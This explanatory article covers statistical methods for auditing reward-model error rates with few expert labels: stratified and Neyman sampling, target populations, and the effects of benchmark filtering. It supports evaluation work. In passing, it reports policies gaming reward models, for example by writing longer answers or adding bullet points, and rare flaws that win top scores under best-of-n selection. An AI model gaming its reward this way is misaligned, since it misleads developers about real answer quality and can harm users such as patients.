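# Auditing reward models with a small number of expert labels: sampling and estimation

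## What an expert audit of a reward model measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of an AI system, usually a language model, in place of a human judge. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Of two responses to the same prompt, it ranks the one with the higher number as better. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training process in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the language model's parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model systematically favours some kind of wrong answer, the language model learns to give that kind of answer.

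An expert audit estimates how often a reward model picks the wrong response from a pair. Domain experts (doctors, if the responses are medical) read pairs of responses and decide which is better, and the auditor counts how often the reward model scores the other one higher. Experts are expensive, so a developer may have ten thousand pairs to check but only enough money for two hundred verdicts. The auditor must therefore choose which pairs the experts will read, then use their verdicts to estimate how often the model is wrong on the rest.

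### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Training starts from pairs too. A labeller sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives the two responses scores r₁ and r₂, the formula puts the probability that a judge prefers the first at

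1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The penalty for each training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the labeller picked. It is 0.31 if the model scored that response one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point lower. Training adjusts the parameters to make the total penalty small, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "logistic regression on reward differences".

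The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A single score of 3.7 therefore has no meaning by itself, so an auditor has to compare two responses and check whether the reward model scored the better one higher.

The formula also has no term for whether a response is true. As Lambert points out, the response a labeller picks is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The model learns whatever predicts the labellers' picks, whether that is medical accuracy or length.

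### Why lay labels need a check

Preference data are expensive even without experts. Lambert writes that they usually cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?* that the data behind open-weight models typically come from paid crowdworkers rather than screened experts.

Crowdworkers can judge many things, but some of their errors are systematic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a labeller who prefers a longer response because it looks more helpful and one who rewards a confident wrong answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 300 non-experts evaluated medical answers written by doctors on an online health platform or by a language model. They judged the AI-written answers to be as valid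 as the doctors', despite low accuracy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than trained experts did on 18 of the 21 components of empathy studied.

The most direct comparison of crowdworker and expert labels comes from MultiPref, a set of 10,461 response pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. Jha took the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. These are probably the easier pairs, but the two groups' labels still differed on 23.6% of them. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the other differing pairs one group chose a winner and the other a tie. Over the whole set, the share of pairs with opposite winners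 ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for turning a split vote into a verdict.

The usual test of a reward model cannot expose mistakes that the model learned from its labellers. Developers hold back some of the labelled pairs and measure how often the model picks the response that the labeller picked, so the test counts the model as correct when it repeats a labeller's mistake.

AI judges, which are language models instructed to compare two responses, cost even less, but they do not solve the problem. Jha tried three, and all of them agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The difference is not large. Under the estimator Jha had committed to in advance, it shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, with intervals touching zero for two of the judges, though all three still leaned toward the crowd. Lambert, who is otherwise optimistic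 about AI-made training data, holds that people still have to create the ground-truth labels for evaluation.

### Trusted reference labels are rare

On hard tasks, an auditor cannot look up the right answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models perform one such task, judging proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, and their estimated agreement with one another was 53% at first. It rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. Dropping pairs of proposals with close scores raised it to 77% and left 92 pairs. The best AI model in the August 2026 test matched the experts' choice on 60% of those pairs. The models were general language models acting as judges, not reward models trained on preferences, but the job and the shortage of labels are the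 same.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *LEGALREWARDBENCH* that there was no reliable way to measure progress in legal reward models. They built a benchmark of 1,331 human-verified pairs. The best general-purpose language model chose correctly on about 87% of them, while models fine-tuned as reward models managed 63% to 78%. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe *Med-RewardBench* as the first benchmark for reward models on medical questions that come with images. It has 1,026 cases, and three general practitioners served as annotators.

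Training a reward model on expert labels would help, but the model would still need an audit. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that reward models trained on scientists' own preferences picked the preferred item in only 62% to 69% of held-out pairs.

Some of that shortfall arises because the experts disagree with each other. In MultiPref, where ties were allowed, the two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues had annotators recheck 5% of their pairs blind, agreement was around 80%. A reward model that judged exactly like a second, equally qualified lawyer would therefore show an "error rate" of about 20% against the first. Because an audit measures disagreement with the experts hired for it, knowing how much those experts disagree with each other helps in interpreting the result.

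What an audit measures also depends on the question the experts are asked. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blinded choices by clinicians, who also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The language model that ranked first by preference received failing scores for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 5.0% for the model that ranked third. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures do not rank them for safety, but they do show that clinicians can prefer a model whose answers often fail on safety. If an auditor asks doctors only which answer is better, the result estimates how often the reward model departs from doctors' preferences, so an auditor who cares about harm has to ask about it explicitly.

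### A pool of 10,000 medical answers

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a reward model for medical answers and 10,000 pairs of responses to medical questions. The auditor draws pairs for the experts to read from this fixed set, called the *pool*. Every pair already has a *cheap label*, which is a verdict from a lay rater or an AI judge. In this example, all the cheap labels come from lay raters. The budget covers 200 *expert labels*, each a doctor's verdict on which response is better, and the audit treats these verdicts as correct. The *error rate* is the share of pairs on which the reward model prefers the response that the expert rejects.

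The reward model and the lay label disagree on 2,000 pairs. If doctors read all of these, they would find the reward model wrong on 1,200 (60%) and the lay label wrong on the other 800, because each pair has only two responses and one of the two choices must be right. The reward model and the lay label agree on the remaining 8,000 pairs, and doctors would find both wrong on 10% of them.

| | Pairs | Reward model wrong | Lay label wrong |
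|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and lay label disagree | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Reward model and lay label agree | 8,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 1,600 (16%) |

The true error rate is therefore 20%, and the lay labels are wrong on 16% of pairs. A real auditor would know only the first column of numbers. The other two let us compare sampling methods against a known truth.

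The reward model disagrees with the lay labels on exactly 20% of pairs, which matches its true error rate only by coincidence. Counting disagreements as errors wrongly includes 800 pairs on which the reward model was right and the lay rater wrong, and misses 800 on which both were wrong. In this pool the two mistakes cancel. If doctors had faulted both on 5% of the pairs where the reward model and lay rater agreed, the true error rate would have been 16%. If they had faulted both on 20% of those pairs, it would have been 28%. The disagreement rate would have been 20% in either case, so the auditor could not have determined the true error rate from the lay labels alone.

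### What 200 random labels buy

The simplest design is *uniform sampling*, in which the auditor draws 200 pairs at random, with every pair equally likely to be chosen, sends them to the doctors, and reports the share on which the reward model was wrong. If the doctors find 40 errors, the estimated error rate is 20%.

A second draw of 200 pairs would give a slightly different figure, perhaps 17% or 24%. *Bias* is the difference between the average estimate over many repeated audits and the true error rate. Uniform sampling has no bias because every pair is equally likely to be sampled. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The *standard error* is the square root of the variance and expresses the spread in percentage points. A *95% interval* is a range the auditor computes from the sample, using a method that would produce a range containing the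 true error rate in 95% of repeated audits.

For uniform sampling the standard error follows from a short calculation. Score each pair 1 if the reward model is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the true error rate is p, these scores have variance p(1 − p), which at p = 0.20 is 0.16. Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, so

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.16/200) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. The interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives about ±5.5 points. (The 1.96 comes from the normal approximation, and better intervals exist for small samples and rare errors.) The auditor does not know p and puts the estimate in its place. One who happens to find 46 errors would report 23%, with an interval from 17.2% to 28.8%.

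The same formula explains the precision of real audits. For 92 pairs and a score of 60%, it gives ±10 percentage points, and Baig and colleagues report intervals of roughly that width. Almost every model they tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

A margin of ±5.5 points is small enough to distinguish a reward model with a 20% error rate from one with a 40% error rate, but too large to show whether this reward model is more or less accurate than the lay raters, whose error rate is 16%.

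To reach ±2 points with uniform sampling, the auditor would need

n = 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.02² ≈ 1,540

expert labels, nearly eight times the budget. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving the interval takes four times as many labels. If a doctor needs five minutes for each pair, which is a guess, 200 labels take about 17 hours and 1,540 take about 128. Both calculations leave out the finite-pool correction, a reduction in the standard error that arises because no pair enters the sample twice. It hardly matters at 200 labels. At the larger size it would bring the requirement down to about 1,330, which the developer still cannot afford.

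Uniform sampling also does not use most of the information the auditor already has. It leaves to chance how many of the 2,000 disputed pairs reach the doctors. The average is 40, but 30 or 50 would not be unusual. A stratified design would fix the number in advance. Uniform sampling also makes no use of the 10,000 lay labels, which are already paid for and right 84% of the time.

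## Choosing the pairs the error rate describes

The reward model in the medical example is wrong on 20% of pairs, but that figure depends on the 10,000 pairs in the pool as much as on the model. The same model would have a lower error rate on a pool with more easy questions. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-14B as a judge on three public sets of response pairs in *R-Align*. It chose the wrong response on 12% of pairs in one set, 26% in another and 35% in the third. Some of that spread comes from the labels, since crowd votes are noisier than checked answers, but the pairs also differ in difficulty.

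The rate also depends on how the tester combines the pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scores reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains and reports the plain average of the six domain scores. The top model scored 98.4% on recognising on-topic answers (495 prompts) but 66.3% on checking precise instructions (160 prompts), and its average was 84.1%. Counting every prompt equally would raise that average to about 88.7%.

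Before drawing any pairs, an auditor has to choose the *target quantity*, which is the number the audit will estimate for a specific population of pairs. There are at least four candidates.

### Four numbers an audit could estimate

The most familiar target is the error rate on *typical pairs*, meaning the prompts users send and the responses current models write. There are still several ways to choose typical pairs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) present a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, that includes 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They sampled the votes so that 20 models appeared equally often, and they left out ties when computing accuracy. Their figures therefore describe an even mix of 20 models on pairs where the voter had a preference. A developer training one medical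 chatbot would probably want pairs in which that chatbot wrote both responses.

Another target is the error rate on the outputs that the reward model selects. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect on the policy (the language model in training). Both can make a rare flaw common. Suppose 1% of responses contain a trick that gives a bad answer the top score. A random pair includes such a response about 2% of the time, so the flaw adds at most two percentage points to the error rate on typical pairs. A batch of 32 responses includes at least one 28% of the time (1 − 0.99³²), and the developer then keeps a bad answer.

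Frick and colleagues looked for this effect. They collected 32 responses to each question, using questions with checkable answers, and tracked how often the response the reward model scored highest was correct as the batch grew. On a set of coding problems, many reward models' top-scored responses were correct less often in larger batches.

An auditor can also weight each error by *harm*. Preferring an answer with a dangerous dose is worse than preferring a clumsy explanation. If eᵢ is 1 when the reward model is wrong on pair i and 0 when it is right, and hᵢ is the harm that an error on that pair would do, the target is

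harm-weighted error rate = Σ hᵢeᵢ / Σ hᵢ.

The weights are value judgments, so the developer should set them before seeing the results.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses harm to training, which is different from harm to patients. It uses a simplified mathematical model of a policy to show that a wrong score hardly matters if the policy almost never writes the response. A wrong score also usually does little damage if it is below the policy's average, because training then steers away from that response. An error can help if it gives a mediocre response a low score and so stops the policy from settling on it. The team built a version of accuracy that does not penalise errors in which the rejected response scores below the policy's average. In tests with four small language models and 13 reward models, this measure usually predicted the gains from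 training better than plain accuracy did. But the evidence is too weak to decide which errors an audit may ignore, because the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, and the tests used another reward model as the ground truth.

A developer choosing between two reward models needs the *difference* between their error rates, which depends only on the pairs where the two models choose differently. The better model can change with the population of pairs. The top-ranked model in Malik and colleagues' results scored 98.4% on recognising on-topic answers, against 80.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 77.6% on mathematics, against Gemini's 89.8%. A developer building a general chatbot and one building a mathematics tutor could therefore reasonably choose different models.

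### When the population shifts

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 medical pairs concern drug interactions, and that the reward model is wrong on 40% of those pairs and 17.8% of the other 9,000. Suppose also that training leads the chatbot to bring up drug interactions more and more often, perhaps because such answers score well, until they appear in 40% of its outputs.

| | Error rate | Share of the pool | Share of outputs after training |
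|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Everything else | 17.8% | 90% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | | 20% | 26.7% |

Each overall rate is the average of the two domain rates, weighted by their shares:

before training: 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 17.8% = 20%

after training: 0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 17.8% = 26.7%

The reward model is the same in both columns, but it now errs on about 27% of the pairs. Harm weights have the same effect as a shift in population. If an error on drug interactions does five times as much harm as any other, the harm-weighted rate in the original pool is 25.7%.

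An auditor who already has 200 labels from the old pool may not need new ones. Each labelled pair can be weighted by its domain's new share divided by its old share, which is 4 for drug interactions and 2/3 for everything else. Inverse-probability weighting applies the same idea to pairs that had unequal chances of being sampled. The weighted average estimates the new error rate, but less precisely, because a uniform sample of 200 contains only about 20 pairs on drug interactions, and those 20 now get 40% of the total weight. The standard error rises from 2.8 to 4.7 percentage points, and the interval widens from ±5.5 to about ±9 points. The 200 old labels give the same precision as about 88 new ones from the shifted population.

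For reweighting to work, the old pool must contain every kind of pair that occurs in the new population, and the error rate within each kind must have stayed the same. Both conditions often hold when users change what they ask about, provided the chatbot still answers each type of question as it did before.

Training the policy is more likely to break them, because it changes how the answers are written. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. If the new answers are longer than any in the old pool, no weighting of the old labels can represent them. The error rate within a domain can also change. If it rose from 40% to 60% on drug interactions, the overall rate after training would be 34.7%, but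 the reweighted old labels would still give 26.7%.

Accuracy on old pairs can miss important differences between reward models. Lai and colleagues compared two reward models whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three test sets, then used each to train a copy of the same language model. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of general knowledge, science, coding and instruction following, one copy kept improving while the other's scores collapsed.

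Both reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and the team suspects that unsound reasons explain the collapse. On one test set, the reward model behind the failed run gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other. For instance, it might prefer the more sympathetic answer because that answer has bullet points. This gives the right verdict as long as sympathetic answers happen to have bullet points, but fails once the policy learns to add bullet points to everything. The explanation is plausible but not established, because an AI model graded the reasons and the comparison covers only two reward models.

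So after substantial training, the auditor should draw new pairs from the trained policy and have experts label them. Comparing the topics, lengths and reward scores of the new outputs with those in the old pool takes no expert time and can show that reweighting is unsafe. But the error rate can change without any visible change in these features, so a close match doesn't establish that reweighting is safe. A few new labels can reliably detect only a large change. With 30 labels on drug interactions, for example, the standard error for that domain is about 9 percentage points.

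### What filtering removes

Benchmark builders often discard pairs on which judges disagree or feel unsure, which also changes the population the error rate describes. TASTE, the test of how well AI models judge safety research proposals, is an extreme case. Baig and colleagues had a language model write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and revised their scores after the paired discussions.

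A pair of proposals qualified only if one researcher reported strong confidence about both and scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs. Only 19 of them compared proposals for the same question, although four researchers comparing three proposals on each of 45 questions make about 540 such comparisons. The other 147 compared proposals for different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which reduced the set to 92.

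The researchers' 77% agreement and the best AI model's 60% both refer to these final 92 pairs. The model's interval of about ±10 points is probably somewhat too narrow, because the same proposals recur in several pairs. Without the confidence and score-gap filters, researchers agreed on 49% of within-question comparisons even after discussion, no better than chance. The 77% applies to pairs that at least one researcher found clear, so it is weak evidence about research proposals in general.

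Smaller choices about which pairs to include also matter. When Baig and colleagues left out the four most frequently recurring proposals, 52 pairs remained and researcher agreement fell to about 70%. The best model, when it could see the research questions, was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. The model would have scored 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of the two types.

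Malik and colleagues used AI judges to filter the factuality questions in their benchmark. GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate, and the team built each test item from one accurate response and three inaccurate ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate of the four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two judges disagreed. The top-ranked reward model failed 15.4% of the remaining items. Its error rate on the unfiltered set could be anywhere from 10.8%, if it would have passed every discarded item, to 40.8%, if it would have failed them all.

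The case for filtering is that some items have no right answer. A label on such an item is close to a coin flip, so a reward model that disagrees with it has not made a mistake. If 30% of labels were coin flips, a perfect reward model would show a 15% error rate, and one that erred on 10% of the other items would show 22%. Baig and colleagues say they look for cases where people agree because it is otherwise unclear what the truth should be.

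The objection to discarding every disagreement is that it removes questions that are merely hard along with those that may have no right answer. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort the 129 disagreements in the recorded discussions behind TASTE by cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. All of these have a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet. A further 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty, where there may be no right answer.

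The defence seems stronger for TASTE. Judgments made with weak or medium confidence matched other researchers' no better than chance, so they could not have served as reference labels anyway. The objection is stronger for the factuality items. One of them asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, which anyone can look up. When two AI judges disagree on a question like that, the more likely explanation is that one of them missed an error, and a reward model may well miss it too. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models had more trouble with language models' natural mistakes than with mistakes inserted on instruction. They still included more items with inserted mistakes (269, against 213), because natural mistakes alone would have given too few items.

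Some filters remove hard items even when the right answer is known. For questions with checkable answers, Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's responses were correct. They had a good reason for the lower limit, since a rare correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning. But the resulting score covers questions of moderate difficulty for the models that answered them.

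An expert audit can leave the pool unfiltered and let the doctors answer "no clear difference". If they gave that answer on 40 of 200 pairs and found the reward model wrong on 32 of the other 160, the auditor would report that 80% of pairs had a clear winner and that the reward model was wrong on 20% of those. With 160 pairs instead of 200, the interval would widen slightly, from ±5.5 to ±6.2 points, but readers could see how much of the pool the error rate leaves out.

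### Accuracy on a benchmark and results after training

Developers mainly want to know how good the language model will be once they have used the reward model. Accuracy predicts this better for some uses than for others, and it predicts it well for best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, and the reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

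The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The same team used 17 reward models to train one language model. Nine reward models, with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69, each raised the language model's score on a set of standard tests from 54 to around 60. The three with the highest benchmark scores, 69 to 73, left it between 54 and 56. The team had built those three from a different base model than the language model, and it attributes their poor results mainly to that mismatch.

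Frick and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They trained copies of a language model with nine reward models and collected 12,190 user votes on the trained models. Benchmark accuracy correlated with those votes at 0.77, and accuracy in a reward model's weakest domains predicted them better than its average accuracy did. With only nine reward models, though, a 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The experiment also used a single base model. Its training method did not have the language model generate new responses as it learned, which gave the model less opportunity to exploit the reward model's flaws.

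Benchmarks that resemble the intended use may predict later results better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares two benchmarks across 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results after training, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its test of personal preferences tracks later results better than other benchmarks. In both cases, the benchmark's creators ran the comparison.

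## Stratified sampling of the pool

The reward model is wrong on 60% of disputed pairs (those on which it and the lay label disagree) and on only 10% of the rest. If a uniform sample of 200 medical pairs happens to include 50 disputed pairs instead of the expected 40, the estimated error rate therefore rises from 20% to about 22.5% on average. *Stratified sampling* removes this source of error without requiring more expert labels. The auditor divides the pool into groups, called *strata*, before any expert labelling starts, and then draws a separate random sample of a fixed size from each.

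### The stratified estimate

Let stratum h contain a share Wₕ of the pool. Doctors read nₕ random pairs from it and find the reward model wrong on a share p̂ₕ of them. The estimated error rate for the whole pool is the average of these rates, weighted by the size of each stratum:

estimate = Σ Wₕp̂ₕ.

In the medical example, the disputed pairs are one stratum (W = 0.2) and the agreed pairs the other (W = 0.8). If doctors find 22 errors in 40 disputed pairs and 20 errors in 160 agreed pairs, the estimate is

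0.2 × 22/40 + 0.8 × 20/160 = 0.11 + 0.10 = 21%.

This estimate is unbiased however the auditor divides the labels among the strata, as long as every stratum gets some. This is because a random sample from a stratum gives that stratum's error rate correctly on average, and the weights are the strata's true shares of the pool. The weights matter whenever the sample's proportions differ from the pool's. If doctors read 100 pairs from each stratum, the reward model would be wrong on about 35% of the pairs they read, but the weighted estimate would still average 20%.

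The samples from different strata are independent, so their variances add:

variance = Σ Wₕ²sₕ²/nₕ.

Here pₕ is the true error rate in stratum h, sₕ² = pₕ(1 − pₕ) is the variance of errors within the stratum, and sₕ is the standard deviation. For disputed pairs, sₕ² is 0.24 and sₕ is 0.49. For agreed pairs, they are 0.09 and 0.30. A real auditor would use the observed error rates instead. With the 42 errors above, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points and the 95% interval is 15.9% to 26.1%.

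### Proportional and Neyman allocation

The simplest way to divide the labels is *proportional allocation*, which gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the pool. In the example that means 40 disputed pairs and 160 agreed ones. Putting nₕ = nWₕ into the variance formula gives (1/n) Σ Wₕsₕ². For uniform sampling, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, and its numerator splits into two parts:

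p(1 − p) = Σ Wₕsₕ² + Σ Wₕ(pₕ − p)²

0.16 = 0.12 + 0.04.

The variance under uniform sampling has two parts, one from variation within strata and one from differences between the strata's error rates. Proportional allocation removes the second part. Because that part is a sum of squares, it can't be negative, so proportional allocation never has a higher variance than uniform sampling. Here it cuts the variance by a quarter, as much as 67 more labels would.

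*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) gives this standard proof for large strata. In a finite pool, proportional allocation can have slightly higher variance than simple random sampling if every stratum has the same error rate. With ten strata in a pool of 10,000, the increase is less than 0.1%. Rounding the allocations to whole labels can also increase the variance slightly.

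*Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, is the division that makes the variance as small as possible. One more label in stratum h lowers the variance by about Wₕ²sₕ²/nₕ². If that gain were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there would help. At the best division the gains are therefore equal, which means that nₕ is proportional to Wₕsₕ:

nₕ = n × Wₕsₕ / Σ Wⱼsⱼ.

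For disputed pairs Wₕsₕ is 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098, and for agreed pairs it is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. Disputed pairs therefore get 29% of the labels, or 58 of the 200.

| Division of 200 labels | Disputed pairs | Agreed pairs | 95% interval | Uniform labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | about 40 | about 160 | ±5.5 points | 200 |
| Proportional | 40 | 160 | ±4.8 points | 267 |
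| Neyman | 58 | 142 | ±4.7 points | 280 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | ±5.1 points | 238 |
| Mostly disputed | 160 | 40 | ±7.6 points | 107 |

The split in the last row does worse than uniform sampling because it gives only 40 labels to the agreed pairs, which make up four fifths of the pool. The reward model fails most often on disputed pairs, but an error in the agreed stratum's estimated error rate moves the overall estimate four times as far as an equal error in the disputed stratum's. With 40 labels, the standard error for the agreed stratum is 4.7 points, which adds 3.8 points (0.8 × 4.7) of uncertainty to the overall estimate. The disputed pairs, with 160 labels, add only 0.8 points. The two combine as squares, so the agreed pairs account for 96% of the variance. In this pool, stratified sampling beats uniform sampling when between 20 and 120 of the 200 labels go to disputed pairs, and does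 worse outside that range.

Neyman allocation would need 190 labels here to match the precision of proportional allocation with 200. The gain is small because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome changes slowly over most of the range of error rates. It is 0.50 at an error rate of 50%, 0.40 at 20% and 0.30 at 10%. It drops quickly only near zero, reaching 0.10 at 1%.

Neyman allocation therefore helps mainly when a large stratum has almost no errors. If the reward model were wrong on 1% of the agreed pairs instead of 10%, Neyman allocation would assign 110 labels to disputed pairs and give an interval of ±2.5 points, compared with ±3.3 under proportional allocation. But if an auditor chose that split expecting a 1% error rate and the true rate was 10%, the interval would be ±5.3 points, wider than the ±4.8 from proportional allocation.

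Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, finds similarly modest gains in a related setting, where an AI judge rates every item and experts review a sample. The estimate uses both sets of ratings, as in stratified prediction-powered inference, and the best allocation depends on how well the judge's ratings predict the experts' in each stratum. With two strata, if the judge's ratings explain 80% of the variation in expert ratings in one and 10% in the other, the best allocation saves up to 12.9% of the expert reviews compared with reviewing the same share of each stratum. If they explain 60% and 30%, it saves about 2%. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, likewise derive a Neyman allocation for estimates that use model predictions.

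A bad allocation can add far more reviews than a good one saves. One of Kim's examples has two equal strata, and the judge explains 80% of the variation in one and 30% in the other. The best allocation needs 94 reviews, while one that puts most of the reviews in the stratum where the judge is more reliable needs 195 for the same precision.

### What to stratify on

Proportional allocation removes the variance between strata, so the best variable to stratify on is one that separates pairs with high error rates from pairs with low ones. In the example, stratifying on disagreement with the lay label removes 25% of the variance.

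Stratifying by domain removes much less of the variance. Separating the drug-interaction pairs from the rest removes only about 3%, because they make up a tenth of the pool.

Domain strata are more useful for guaranteeing enough labels on a small but important group. *Efficient Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings under Stratified Sampling* (Gronsbell, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes this use in medical records research, where experts read patients' charts to check a model's diagnoses. A uniform sample would contain too few cases of a rare disease, so researchers may read more charts with its billing code. They then weight the results to match the full set of patients. In the medical pool, raising the number of drug-interaction labels from 20 to 50 would cut the standard error for that domain from 11 points to 7, and the overall interval would widen only from ±5.5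 to ±5.7 points.

The *score margin*, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses, can be computed for every pair without expert labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the wider the margin, the less likely a labeller is to prefer the lower-scoring response. But the margin predicts the choices of the people whose labels trained the model, who were usually not experts. If they taught the model to prefer confident wrong answers, it may prefer those answers by large margins.

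An auditor who has expert labels from an earlier audit can combine these signals into a *predicted error*, an estimate of the chance that the reward model is wrong about a given pair. Fogliato and colleagues prove that if these estimates are accurate, the auditor can form the best strata for proportional allocation from them alone. These strata minimise the spread of predicted errors within each stratum, which is the goal of k-means, a standard clustering method.

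They tested this on 34 image-classification tasks, estimating the accuracy of an image model called CLIP from small labelled samples. Each test used ten strata and compared the *mean squared error* with that of uniform sampling. This is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value, and it equals the variance when the estimate is unbiased. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, strata based on image content cut the mean squared error by 3%, strata based on CLIP's own confidence cut it by 27%, and strata based on the confidence of a larger version of CLIP cut it by 49%. Across all 34 tasks, strata based on the larger model reduced it by between 0% and 82%. For a reward model audit, this suggests that a stronger AI judge would be a better basis for strata than the reward model's own score margin.

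Stratifying preference data gives smaller but still useful gains. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used three public sets of response pairs with human judgments, and had two AI judges estimate the chance that people would prefer a given response. They grouped the pairs by these scores and revealed human judgments only for the pairs each sampling plan selected. Using five groups with proportional allocation cut the mean squared error by 6% to 38% at sample sizes of 32 to 143 labels, depending on the data and the judge. In separate tests with larger samples, the gain essentially disappeared when they shuffled the scores, which confirms that it came from the information in the scores.

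### How many strata a small budget supports

More strata can separate easy pairs from hard ones more finely, but they leave fewer labels in each stratum. Liu, Zou and colleagues measured this trade-off at small budgets. The table shows how much stratification reduced mean squared error for one of the two judges, a Qwen model, compared with a sample that ignored the scores.

| Data | Labels | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups |
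|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 32 | 15.9% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 100 | 30.3% | 37.7% | 36.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 143 | 9.3% | 12.9% | 13.7% |

Dividing the pool into five groups gives most of the gain, and with more groups the strata can become too small. The pairs in HelpSteer3 fall into four types of task, and the team divided each type separately, so ten groups per type made 40 strata, 30 of which received only two labels each.

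Fogliato and colleagues expect precision to keep improving as the number of strata grows. That is reasonable for the estimate itself, but an auditor also has to report an interval, which depends on the estimated spread in each stratum. If 50 labels are split evenly over five strata, each stratum gets ten, and one with a 5% error rate has a 60% chance of showing no errors. The usual formula then treats that stratum as adding no uncertainty. Two or three strata are therefore reasonable for 50 labels, and about five for 100 to 300. Ten is possible near 300 labels if no stratum is tiny.

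### When the estimated spread is wrong

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation in each stratum before the experts have labelled anything. The auditor can estimate it as √(q(1 − q)), where q is the error rate an AI judge predicts for the stratum. This works badly when the judge is overconfident, because strata with predicted error rates near zero then get very few labels.

Fogliato and colleagues found that Neyman allocation helped on one dataset and hurt on another. On Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs, proportional allocation with strata from the larger model cut the mean squared error by 66% compared with uniform sampling, and Neyman allocation cut it by 76%. CLIP made few mistakes on the photographs with high predicted accuracy, so labeling many of them would have added little information. On Pascal VOC, another photograph dataset, proportional allocation cut the error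 by 26%, but Neyman allocation raised it by 14%. The stratum with the highest predicted accuracy still contained many mistakes, and Neyman allocation gave it too few labels.

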